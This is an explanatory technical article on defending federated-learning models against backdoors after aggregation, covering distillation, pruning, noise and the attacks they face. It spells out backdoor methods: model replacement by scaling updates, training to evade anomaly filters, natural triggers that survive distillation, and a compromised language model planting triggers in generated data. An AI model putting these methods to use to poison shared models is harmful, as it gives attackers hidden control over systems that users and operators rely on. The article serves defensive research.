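# Removing backdoors from a federated model after aggregation: distillation, neuron pruning and noise, and what they cost

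## Federated learning, backdoors and what a server can do after averaging

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its private data and sends only the resulting parameters, or the changes to them, to a central server. The server combines these into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for tasks such as next-word prediction on phones, where the useful data are sensitive and differ from public datasets.

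Federated learning protects clients' data, but it also stops the server from checking how a client trained. An attacker who controls a client can submit a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The backdoor can survive aggregation into the global model. The server can then try to weaken it by altering the global model, mainly through distillation, neuron pruning or added noise.

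### One training round

At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model, $w_t$. Client $k$ makes one or more passes over its $n_k$ training examples and returns a model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then aggregates the returned models. Under Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, it takes their weighted mean:

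$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\right)$$

The sums run over the clients in the round, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. The right-hand form gives the same result in terms of changes, often called updates.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks may not produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. FedAvg meets this second condition because every client starts each round from the same model.

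The weights $n_k/n$ are a weak point because the server must trust each client's reported $n_k$. If nine clients hold 500 examples each and a tenth client claims 4,500, that client gets half of the total weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for federated backdoors, gives all clients equal weight for this reason, as does the worked example below.

### Backdoors and the two measures of success

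A trigger is the input pattern or feature that activates a backdoor. It can be a small square of pixels that the attacker pastes into an image, or a feature that already occurs in ordinary images, which activates the backdoor without anyone altering the photograph. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used green cars as a trigger in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker wanted the global model to label green cars as birds while classifying everything else correctly. The attacker trained on 27 of the dataset's 30 green cars, and the researchers tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three.

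Two numbers describe the result. With $f$ for the model, $D_{\text{trig}}$ for a set of triggered test inputs, $\tau$ for the attacker's chosen output and $D_{\text{clean}}$ for ordinary test inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{\text{trig}} : f(x) = \tau\}|}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}, \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{clean}} : f(x) = y\}|}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}$$

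An attacker needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high, since an operator is unlikely to deploy a model that fails at its ordinary task. A defender wants a low attack success rate with little loss of clean accuracy. Either number alone can mislead. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that resetting the parameters to random values removes any backdoor but leaves a worthless model. The floor for attack success is also not always zero. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests with a pixel trigger, a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the test images really were birds, the target class. A tester can avoid this by leaving images of the target class out of the triggered set.

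### Model replacement

An attacker who only trains on mislabelled images achieves little, because averaging shrinks its change along with everyone else's. Suppose there are ten clients of equal weight, and one parameter in the attacker's backdoored model is 0.3 above its current global value. Submitting that change moves the average by 0.3/10 = 0.03, and later rounds soon erase the effect. To move the average by 0.3, the attacker has to submit a change of 3.0. Multiplying every parameter's change by ten makes the new global model very close to the attacker's, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the technique model replacement.

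In their notation the server updates the global model $G^t$ by

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

where $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model of client $i$, $m$ is the number of clients in the round, $n$ is now the number of clients overall, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. An attacker who wants the global model to become $X$ submits $\gamma(X - G^t) + G^t$ with $\gamma = n/\eta$. Setting $\eta = n/m$ gives the plain average, and then $\gamma = m$, the factor of ten in the example. In the CIFAR-10 tests $n$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so the attacker multiplied by 100.

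The calculation assumes that the honest clients' changes cancel out, which is roughly true only late in training. If the nine honest changes in the example add up to −0.4, the average moves by 0.26 instead of 0.3. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that the changes did not cancel in its experiments, so it treated the multiplier as an adjustable number between 1 and the number of clients. Attackers also have a reason to choose a smaller multiplier, since it makes their change less conspicuous. Bagdasaryan and colleagues still measured high attack success with multipliers below $n/\eta$.

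A single malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting clean accuracy. The rate then declined gradually as honest clients kept training. Backdoors planted late in training lasted longest, because by then the honest updates mostly cancel out and no longer overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor. With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned data. Removing the attacker afterwards therefore doesn't fix the model. *CRFL* (2021), a method for guaranteed robustness, assumes in its threat model that the global model is infected from the round of the attack onwards, even if the malicious clients train honestly afterwards.

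Plain FedAvg has no protection against backdoors. In tests on two traffic-sign datasets, *FL-PBM* (2026) found that attack success rates under FedAvg often stayed near 90–100%, even after training had converged.

### Why filtering before the average falls short

The server can inspect updates and discard suspicious ones before averaging, but honest updates usually differ so much that even a change multiplied by 100 may not stand out. Client data are typically non-IID, which means that the clients' datasets differ in their mix of classes or features. One phone may hold mostly photographs of dogs and another mostly screenshots, so models trained on them change in different directions and by different amounts. A filter strict enough to catch a careful attacker will also discard updates from honest clients with unusual data, which federated learning is meant to learn from.

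The spread of honest updates also helps an attacker avoid detection, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two ways to exploit it. If the filter checks only the size of a change, the attacker trains a backdoored model and then scales up its change to exactly the permitted size. If the filter is more elaborate, the attacker includes it in the training objective, minimising $\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}$, where the first term measures errors on both ordinary and backdoored inputs and the second measures how abnormal the model is by the filter's criteria. They also showed that Krum, a rule that keeps only the submitted model closest to its neighbours, can make the attack easier. Honest models scatter widely, so Krum has a good chance of keeping a backdoored model placed near the current global model. Replacing the mean with a median lowered the accuracy of their word-prediction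 model from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attacker present.

Later work also finds that malicious updates are hard to distinguish from benign ones. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, plotted malicious updates that fell inside the clusters of benign ones. *FedBAP* (2025) compared several defences on CIFAR-10 and found that most lost both robustness and accuracy as the client data grew more uneven. According to *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), existing defences struggle to distinguish deviations caused by non-IID data from those caused by a backdoor, whether they drop suspicious updates or give them less weight. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, advises more conservative filtering on non-IID data and suggests that strongly uneven data may require a trusted signal, such as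 a validation set at the server.

Researchers are still developing filters, though. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls detection before aggregation the main direction of research, and the reported results for recent filters are much better. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of benign clients on non-IID data, against 31–32% for the nearest comparably effective method, and kept attack success below 2.1%. These results come from the developers' own tests, and a filter that does well in such tests may still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

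Fenaux and colleagues make the clearest argument for also defending the model after averaging. They classify attacks by $\delta$, the distance between the expected malicious update and the expected benign one. Filters and robust averaging rules work when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious update is then an outlier or hits the rule's limit. Repairing the aggregated model, in their case by briefly training it on a small clean dataset, works when $\delta$ is small, because a faintly inserted backdoor takes little retraining to erase and the rest of the model survives. If a filter catches everything above some $\delta_1$ and a repair removes everything below some $\delta_2$, an attacker has only the range between them, if there is one. The claim that this range can vanish is a conjecture, but experiments support it. Three of their combined defences withstood every attack they tried, including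 one by an attacker who knew the defence and all the honest updates in advance. The same kind of attacker broke 13 other defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, sometimes with one. The definition of $\delta$ assumes that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution. With strongly non-IID data, $\delta_1$ presumably rises, leaving more attacks for the repair to handle.

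### Distillation, pruning and noise

In distillation, the server trains a student model to imitate the outputs of one or more teacher models on a reference dataset that the server holds. This is meant to keep the student from learning a teacher's backdoor, since ordinary reference inputs contain no trigger and so give the student no example of the hidden behaviour.

Pruning removes dormant neurons, those with low average activation on clean inputs, because a backdoor is thought to rely on them. The server doesn't have the clients' data, so the clients report to it which neurons are dormant.

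Noise methods first clip a vector of parameters or changes, scaling it down to a set maximum length, and then add Gaussian noise. Clipping limits how far a malicious client can push the model, and the noise is meant to disrupt the fine parameter adjustments that encode the backdoor.

What an operator can run depends first of all on what the server has access to.

| Method | Individual client models | Reference data | Extra client cooperation |
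|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling the client models into one | Yes | Yes, labelled or not | No |
| Distilling the global model into a new student | No | Yes, and it must be clean | No |
| Pruning neurons that clients report as dormant | No | A validation set, to decide how far to prune | Yes: lists of dormant neurons |
| Clipping each client's change, then adding noise | Yes, if the server does the clipping | No | Only if the clients do the clipping |
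| Clipping the global model and adding noise | No | No | No |

The pruning row follows the procedure in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). In its comparison, the survey marks pruning as needing access to every client's update, but the steps it describes use only the clients' lists, the global model and a validation set.

Researchers disagree about whether the server can have clean reference data. Dao and colleagues assume it has none, and argue that a defence that requires such data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the data can come from a trusted client, public sources or users who opt in, and that 1–4% of the total training data is a reasonable limit. Their own clean set had 2,000 images, fewer than the average client's 2,400. Using public or volunteered data does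 not harm any client's privacy, so the objection seems too broad. It is harder to find reference data that resemble the clients' data. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated learning because people's messages and photographs differ from what is publicly available, and a reference set that misses part of what the clients' data cover is a poor basis for repairing the model.

### What secure aggregation rules out

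Many deployments add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the client updates, because a single update can leak information about the data used to compute it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server therefore cannot detect a malicious update or trace it to its sender unless the protocol itself includes a check. In 2018 they considered adding such a check a difficult open problem.

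This rules out ordinary filters and the usual form of two methods in the table. The server cannot distill the client models into one, because it has no separate teachers, and it cannot clip each client's change. Clients could clip their own changes, but a malicious client can skip the step. The server can still use any method that works on the finished global model, including adding noise and distilling from the global model. It can also prune if the clients are willing to send their lists, but those lists travel outside the sum of updates and come from malicious clients as well as honest ones.

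### Once after training, or in every round

A server can refine the global model once, after training ends, or in every round. Distilling the client models fits naturally into each round because it replaces averaging. In FedDF, for example, the student becomes the next round's global model. Pruning, as Nguyen and colleagues present it, repairs a model that already contains the backdoor, so the server can prune after training ends.

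A single refinement can be slow, and the operator can inspect the result before release. But it protects only a model that is no longer being updated. Deployed federated models often continue to take in updates, so a malicious client may plant the backdoor again. Refining the model in every round addresses each new attack soon after it arrives, but one extra minute per round adds more than 33 hours over 2,000 rounds. Every client also starts the next round from the refined model, so any accuracy lost in refinement reaches all of them, and local training may not recover it.

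### Different names for the same defences

Anyone comparing published results should check what each author counts as a repair. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, sort defences by mechanism. They class distillation and pruning as model refinement, filters and robust averaging rules as robust aggregation, and CRFL, which clips the global model and adds noise, as certified robustness.

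Most others sort defences by stage: before, during or after aggregation. Sources disagree on where to divide the last two, because clipping and noise are applied at the moment of averaging. Nguyen and colleagues place both weak noise (Gaussian noise too small to give a useful privacy guarantee) and CRFL during aggregation, and *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) places privacy noise and model smoothing there too. Dao and colleagues list weak noise and CRFL as post-aggregation defences, and Hu and colleagues list weak noise and pruning. Obioma and colleagues' post-aggregation class consists of pruning, distillation, trigger reconstruction and unlearning, and they say that such methods require clean data, though noise does not. *BackFed* gives two examples of post-aggregation defences, both of them noise methods, so a poor score for that class in its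 tests would not be evidence about distillation or pruning.

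## Distilling the client models into one on a reference dataset

The server can use all the client models as teachers for a single student, instead of only averaging them. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020) introduced FedDF, the version that most later work builds on, in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*. They wanted a more accurate global model from non-IID clients, so they did not test FedDF against backdoors or compare it with security methods. Later researchers adapted it into defences, whose effectiveness depends largely on details of the original procedure.

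### One round of FedDF

1. As in FedAvg, $m$ clients train the global model $w_t$, and each client $k$ returns a model $w_{t+1}^k$.
2. The server computes the FedAvg average of these models, $u_0$, and uses it as the student's starting point.
3. The server draws a batch of reference inputs and runs every client model on them. For an input $x$, the model with parameters $w$ produces a vector of logits $z(w,x)$, which are raw scores, one per class.
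4. The server averages the teachers' logits and turns the average into probabilities with the softmax function $\sigma$:

$$p(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} z(w_{t+1}^k, x)\right), \qquad \sigma(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

5. The server runs the student on the same inputs to get $q(x) = \sigma(z(u_{j-1},x))$, and measures how far it is from the teachers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

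$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

6. The server changes the student's parameters by one gradient step that reduces the divergence, averaged over the batch: $u_j = u_{j-1} - \eta\,\nabla_{u}\mathrm{KL}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The server repeats steps 3 to 6 up to $N$ times, and the final student becomes $w_{t+1}$. The divergence is zero when the student and teachers give identical probabilities. The target $p(x)$ is a soft label because it spreads probability over all the classes. Many distillation methods soften it further by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, the class with the higher logit gets a probability of 88% at $T=1$ and 62% at $T=4$. FedDF uses no temperature.

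For clients training on CIFAR-10, the reference dataset was CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs sorted into 100 other classes. For clients training on CIFAR-100, it was a shrunken version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The server used batches of 128 images and the Adam optimiser, with an initial step size of 0.001. It trained for at most 10,000 steps and stopped early if validation performance had not improved for 1,000 steps. The reference images need no labels, but the stopping rule needs a labelled validation set, which Lin and colleagues built by holding back a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images.

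FedDF worked well for its intended purpose, reaching the target accuracy in fewer rounds than FedAvg. The experiments used the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ to control how uneven the clients' data were. At $\alpha = 100$, all clients have nearly the same mix of classes, and at $\alpha = 0.1$, most of a client's data come from a few classes. With 20 clients, eight of which took part in each round, FedDF needed about 20 rounds to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$, while FedAvg needed about 104. At $\alpha = 0.1$, FedDF needed about 39 rounds to reach 75%, and FedAvg needed about 325.

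### The argument from the absent trigger

Distillation is expected to remove a backdoor because the reference data does not contain the trigger. Recent tests support this for students that start without the teacher's parameters. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored ImageNet classifiers with four standard kinds of artificial trigger, then used clean images to distil each into a smaller network whose different shape prevented it from inheriting the teacher's parameters. Attack success fell from between 96% and 100% in the teachers to below 1% in every student, and the students were about as accurate as one distilled from a clean teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier backdoor attacks on language models also mostly failed to pass from teacher to student, and attributes this to the triggers rarely occurring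 in distillation data.

Both works also show how an attacker can get around this. Lee and colleagues searched clean images for a pattern that many of them share, such as a patch in the bottom-right corner or a low-frequency component. They changed the labels of the 3–5% of training images with that pattern to the target class, without altering the pixels. At test time they activated the backdoor by copying the pattern into other images. Clean reference images also contain the pattern, so they activate the teacher's backdoor during distillation and the student learns it. Attack success in the students was 95–99%. The language-model attacks in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* also used triggers chosen to fit the data a user would probably distill on. The attacker needed some knowledge of that data, but a guess from an overlapping domain was enough.

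Backdoor attacks on federated learning can use natural triggers, such as the green cars in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work, and a reference dataset with ordinary street photographs will contain some green cars. Still, the attacker in these two works controlled the only teacher. In FedDF, a malicious client is one teacher among several, and the honest teachers will classify a green car as a car. Whether the student learns the backdoor then depends on how the server combines the teachers' predictions.

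### The student's starting weights

The clean results above do not apply to FedDF, because FedDF's student starts from the average of the client models. If the backdoor survives averaging, it is in the student before distillation begins. A model replacement attack is designed to make that average nearly equal to the attacker's model.

Distillation on clean reference data does not directly train the student to lose a backdoor it already has. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the student's logit for class $c$ is $q_c - p_c$. Where the student's predictions already match the teachers', this is zero, so those images do not change the parameters. The reference images do not contain the trigger, so no term in the objective penalises the student's response to it. Distillation may still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, since the student's predictions differ from the teachers'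 on some images and the resulting updates may disturb the parameters that hold the backdoor. The size of this effect depends on chance and on how long training runs. In one CIFAR-100 test, Lin and colleagues found that 100 steps brought the student close to its best accuracy. Stopping there saves time but leaves the student near its starting weights, and the validation accuracy used to decide when to stop does not measure the backdoor.

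The obvious remedy is to start the student somewhere else. Lin and colleagues tried starting from the previous round's global model, for reasons unrelated to security, and accuracy suffered:

| Clients' data | Student starts from this round's average | Student starts from the previous global model |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 80.4% | 74.1% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 71.8% | 62.9% |

These figures are for CIFAR-10 with 40 passes over the local data per round. The previous model is also a safe starting point only if no earlier attack has left a backdoor in it. A student with random initial weights would avoid both problems, but it would have to learn the whole task from the reference dataset in every round.

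FedDF has a rule that could exclude some backdoored models, though it wasn't designed for that. Before averaging, Lin and colleagues dropped client models whose accuracy on the validation set was no better than chance. A model whose changes the attacker has multiplied by 100 may well classify badly enough to be dropped, which would keep it out of both the starting average and the teachers. A model with a smaller multiplier and normal accuracy would pass.

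### Mean and median logits

The other weak point is the averaging of logits in step 4. Logits have no upper limit, so one teacher can outweigh all the others. Suppose that ten teachers look at the same image. Nine give the correct class a logit of 2 and the attacker's class 0. The tenth gives the correct class 0 and the attacker's class 30. The mean logits are 1.8 for the correct class and 3.0 for the attacker's, a margin of

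$$\frac{9 \times 2 - 30}{10} = -1.2$$

so the student learns to prefer the attacker's class, with a probability of about 77% if only these two classes matter. The median logits are 2 and 0. The margin is then 2 in favour of the correct class, and it would stay there if the attacker raised 30 to 3,000.

Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) therefore take the median for each class in *FedRAD* and train the student on the result. They also note that FedBE, another distillation method, converts each teacher's logits to probabilities before averaging. This also limits the damage, because no teacher can contribute more than a probability of 1. In the example, the correct class would keep about 79%.

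FedRAD's second change concerns the student's starting point. For every reference image and every class, the server records which client supplied the median logit. With 10,000 images and ten classes there are 100,000 such records. A client's score $p_k$ is its share of them, and the server uses the scores to weight the average from which the student starts:

$$u_0 = \sum_k \frac{n_k\,p_k}{\sum_i n_i\,p_i}\; w_{t+1}^k$$

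A client whose outputs are usually extreme rarely supplies the median, so its model gets little weight in the average. The formula still relies on $n_k$, the dataset size each client reports.

Sturluson and colleagues tested FedRAD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 30 clients and 30 rounds. Faulty clients added heavy random noise to their parameters, and malicious clients trained with every label set to 0. The table gives the error rate on test digits when ten of the 30 clients were faulty or malicious.

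| Method | Ten faulty clients, IID | Ten faulty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Ten malicious clients, IID | Ten malicious, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.0% | 90.1% | 17.3% | 38.1% |
| FedDF | 90.1% | 89.7% | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| FedDF with median logits | 81.0% | 90.1% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| FedRAD | 5.4% | 12.6% | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| FedRAD with noise as reference data | 5.3% | 13.1% | 90.2% | 59.5% |

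With no bad clients, all five had an error of 5–6% on IID data and 9–10% at $\alpha = 0.1$. The median made almost no difference on this easy task, even on non-IID data, where it might be expected to hurt because only a few teachers are accurate on some classes.

Distilling on mean logits did worse than plain averaging against malicious clients, although the FedDF results varied widely between runs. Using median logits fixed most of this but did not help against faulty clients. FedDF with median logits and FedRAD compute the student's targets in the same way and differ only in the student's starting weights. With faulty clients, FedDF started from the plain average, which the noise had ruined, and its error stayed at 81–90%, while FedRAD started from the score-weighted average and had an error of 5–13%. This is good evidence that distillation may fail to repair bad starting weights, though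 the damage here came from gross noise, not a backdoor. Score weighting has a limit too, since FedRAD's error rose to 60%, even on IID data, with ten faulty, ten malicious and only ten honest clients.

None of these attacks used a trigger, so the experiments don't show that FedRAD removes backdoors, and there is reason to doubt that it does. The median helps when a bad teacher's predictions on the reference images are unusual, as they are when a client labels everything 0. A carefully backdoored model makes ordinary predictions on those images. It would supply the median about as often as an honest client, get a normal score and enter the starting average at full weight. If honest teachers are the majority, the median could stop a natural trigger that occurs in the reference data, because the malicious teacher's predictions would then stand out.

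### Filtering the teachers first

The alternative is to remove malicious models before they become teachers or enter the starting average. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RKD, which applies two filters before distillation.

The first filter measures how closely each client's parameter vector $w_{t+1}^k$ points in the same direction as the current global model $w_t$:

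$$s_k = \frac{w_{t+1}^k \cdot w_t}{\|w_{t+1}^k\|\,\|w_t\|}$$

The server groups these scores with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and treats isolated points as outliers. It keeps the group with the highest mean score and labels the rest malicious. The second filter takes the median of each parameter across the remaining clients and measures each model's distance from the resulting median model. The server drops models beyond a threshold, for example the mean distance plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

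The models that pass the filter are the teachers, and the student starts from their aggregate. The server averages the teachers' logits, divides by a temperature and trains the student on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in FedDF. It keeps a running average of the student's parameters after each pass over the reference data, and that average becomes the new global model. Flagged clients don't receive it and continue from their own local models until they are cleared in a later round, or, in a variant, receive a copy with a tiny amount of noise added so that they can't tell they have been flagged.

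Alharbi and colleagues ran 30 clients on CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with 20%, 40% or 60% of the clients malicious. Each malicious client put the trigger on half of its training images. They tried five attacks:

- A3FL keeps adjusting the trigger as the global model changes.
- F3BA flips the signs of a few selected parameters. It comes from Fang and Chen, who also aimed it at FedDF and FedRAD.
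- DBA splits the trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part.
- ADBA optimises the trigger to survive distillation.
- TSBA scales the malicious change to a size that looks normal.

They report clean accuracy above 80% and attack success below 17%. With no attack, the success rate was close to zero, so 17% would mean a backdoor still worked on up to one in six triggered inputs. They also warn that some of the competing methods collapsed on very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$), so the low attack success rates of those methods don't show that they removed the backdoor.

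Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD with its two filters and its distillation step removed in different combinations. Distillation alone worked reasonably well when 20% of clients ran DBA, but much less well at 40%, and when 60% ran F3BA the attack largely succeeded. With the first filter added back, the method worked well at 20% but still got worse at higher shares. With both filters and no distillation, attack success was low, but clean accuracy was about 20% lower than with the full method. So the filters provided most of the protection, and distillation mainly restored accuracy. The result with 20% of clients attacking suggests that distillation may help against a minority of attackers, but it doesn't show whether distillation removed the backdoor or the backdoor was already weak. A better test would measure attack success on the same model just before and after distillation, with a backdoored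 client left among the teachers.

The filter favours the group of clients that has moved least in direction from the old global model, so it might keep a large group of attackers making small changes. TSBA and A3FL limit the size of their changes, but none of the five attacks was designed against this rule. The clustering also uses an odd minimum group size, $\max(2, \lceil 0.2N - r\rceil)$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $r$ the round, counted from zero. For 30 clients this starts at 6 and reaches 2 in the fifth round, where it stays. Yet Alharbi and colleagues found that a fixed minimum of 2 let malicious models dominate. If both are right, the first four rounds largely determine whether malicious models dominate, which would be a problem for a deployment that an attacker can join later.

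Several newer methods also focus on identifying bad clients rather than on the distillation step. USD-FL (2025) runs the client models on a reserve dataset and flags clients whose logits lie far from the others', according to Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026). Their own method, presented in *LiBRA*, needs no dataset. Each client starts from random patterns and adjusts them until its model strongly assigns them to a given class, then reports the average logits for each class. For ten classes this gives 100 numbers, which the server compares instead of up to 4.9 million parameters. Under a backdoor attack, this comparison ranked malicious clients almost exactly as well as comparing parameters did. But all the clients had IID data. Clients also compute the numbers themselves, so a malicious client could send forged ones, which Tijani and colleagues leave to future work. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026)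 mentions FilterFL, another recent defence that needs no data, which tries to identify and exclude the backdoor components of updates during aggregation.

### How close the reference data must be

If only accuracy matters, FedDF does not need a reference dataset that closely matches the clients' data. CIFAR-100 images worked for CIFAR-10 although the classes differ, and images from a pre-trained generator caused no noticeable loss. The dataset can also be small. In a test with CIFAR-100 clients, Lin and colleagues got reasonable results with about half as many reference images as a single client held. Accuracy dropped abruptly when the reference data was random noise, and it also fell when the task was much broader than the reference data. When the clients trained on ImageNet and the server distilled on STL-10, a ten-class photograph set, the student was about 6% less accurate than its teachers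 combined, while the gap on CIFAR-10 was negligible.

A defence needs better data, because the server also uses them to tell good clients from bad. In the last row of the table above, FedRAD used uniform noise in place of digits. It still caught the faulty clients, whose outputs are abnormal on any input. Against malicious clients with IID data, its error was 90.2%, exactly that of a model that labels every test digit 0. Noise images presumably don't reveal the difference between a model that has learned the digits and one that has learned to answer 0. Tijani and colleagues avoid this problem by first fitting the patterns to each model.

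The defences have mostly been tested with very good reference data. Sturluson and colleagues used MNIST digits for MNIST clients. RKD used a reference dataset separate from the clients' data and 16% the size of the total training data, or about 8,000 images for CIFAR-10. That is four times the maximum in the 1–4% range that Fenaux and colleagues consider reasonable, although their method needs labelled reference data and RKD does not. An operator with less data, or data from another source, may not get RKD's published accuracy.

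Using closer data does not always make distillation safer, though. Lee and colleagues distilled their natural-trigger teachers on several other datasets. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, attack success in the student was 100%. On computer-generated images it was 95–100%, even though clean accuracy was only about 15%. Attack success fell to zero only on a 50-class selection from ImageNet that left out the attacker's target class. With that class included, it was 95–100%. A server can't use this as a defence unless it knows the target class. Even then, the student may simply have stopped predicting that class because it never saw examples of it.

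### When the reference data are poisoned

So far the reference dataset has been clean. An attacker who can influence it can plant a backdoor in the global model in a way that no inspection of the clients will reveal. Li, Wu and Wang (2023) tested this in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. "Heterogeneous" here means that the clients use different network architectures, so the server can't average their parameters. They studied FedMD, in which the clients train first on a shared, labelled public dataset and then on their private data. The clients then exchange logits on the public dataset, and each client trains towards the average.

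In the attack, the server generates the public dataset with a large language model that the attacker has compromised. Hidden instructions make the language model add a trigger to some examples and mislabel them. For image datasets, the language model writes the prompts for an image generator. In the main tests, every client was honest, and 20% of the examples in each class other than the target class carried the trigger.

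With 50 clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, attack success was 84%, against 7% without the attack, and clean accuracy fell from 48% to 43%. With five clients and IID data, attack success was still about 75% when only 5% of the examples were poisoned. Using only a fifth of the public dataset in each exchange reduced attack success by no more than 12%. The attack was less reliable on text, reaching only 20% success on news articles sorted into four topics, with five clients and non-IID data. Private training on clean data did not reliably erase the backdoor, because the models relearned it with each exchange of logits on the poisoned examples.

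FedDF and the defences built on it are less exposed to this, because they ignore the reference labels. If the server distills on triggered images and all the teachers are honest, the teachers classify the images by their real content, and the student learns to ignore the trigger. The danger arises when the reference dataset contains triggers and a malicious client's model responds to them. Li and colleagues tested a similar case as a comparison, with one malicious client and a public dataset that included triggered examples with correct labels. With five clients and non-IID data, attack success was 74% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 42% for news topics, but only 8% on CIFAR-10, about the level without an attack. With 50 clients, five of them taking part in each round, the attack failed on all three tasks. One malicious teacher in five could therefore sometimes pass on its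 backdoor when the server averaged logits. The median would probably have prevented this, because the other four teachers would have disagreed with the malicious one on the triggered examples, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

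## Cleaning a single backdoored model by distillation or unlearning

Once training has ended, or when secure aggregation hides the individual client models, the server may have only the global model. It then has no teachers from honest clients whose predictions could outweigh those of a malicious one. Distilling the global model into an exact copy of itself would achieve nothing, because the two would already give the same outputs on every reference image. To make teacher and student differ in a way that weakens the backdoor, the server can retrain the teacher, randomise part of the student, or subtract an attacker's past updates from the student. A recent alternative, SCRUB-FL, uses no teacher and trains the model directly on imitations of the trigger.

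### Neural Attention Distillation

In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), Li, Lyu and colleagues use a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as the teacher and the original model, with its backdoor intact, as the student. The defender fine-tunes the copy by training it a little further on a small set of clean, labelled images, which weakens the backdoor but usually leaves some of it. The student then trains on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

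An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. A convolutional layer's output $F$ consists of $C$ channels, each a grid of activations. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) squares the activations and adds them up across channels:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

If two channels have activations of 3 and 1 at some position, the map's value there is 10. When a trigger in the corner of an image controls the prediction, the map is largest in that corner. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the student $S$ minimises

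$$\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification error. The second, weighted by $\beta$, compares the teacher's and student's maps after each of $K$ groups of layers. Each map is divided by its length, so the second term compares only the maps' shapes.

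Li and colleagues tested six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The defender had 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) and made ten passes over that data.

| Defence | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
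| NAD | 7.2% | 80.8% |

NAD did worst against the Trojan attack, which still succeeded 19.6% of the time. Average attack success fell almost to zero when NAD used 20% of the training data, but was 35.9% when it used 1%.

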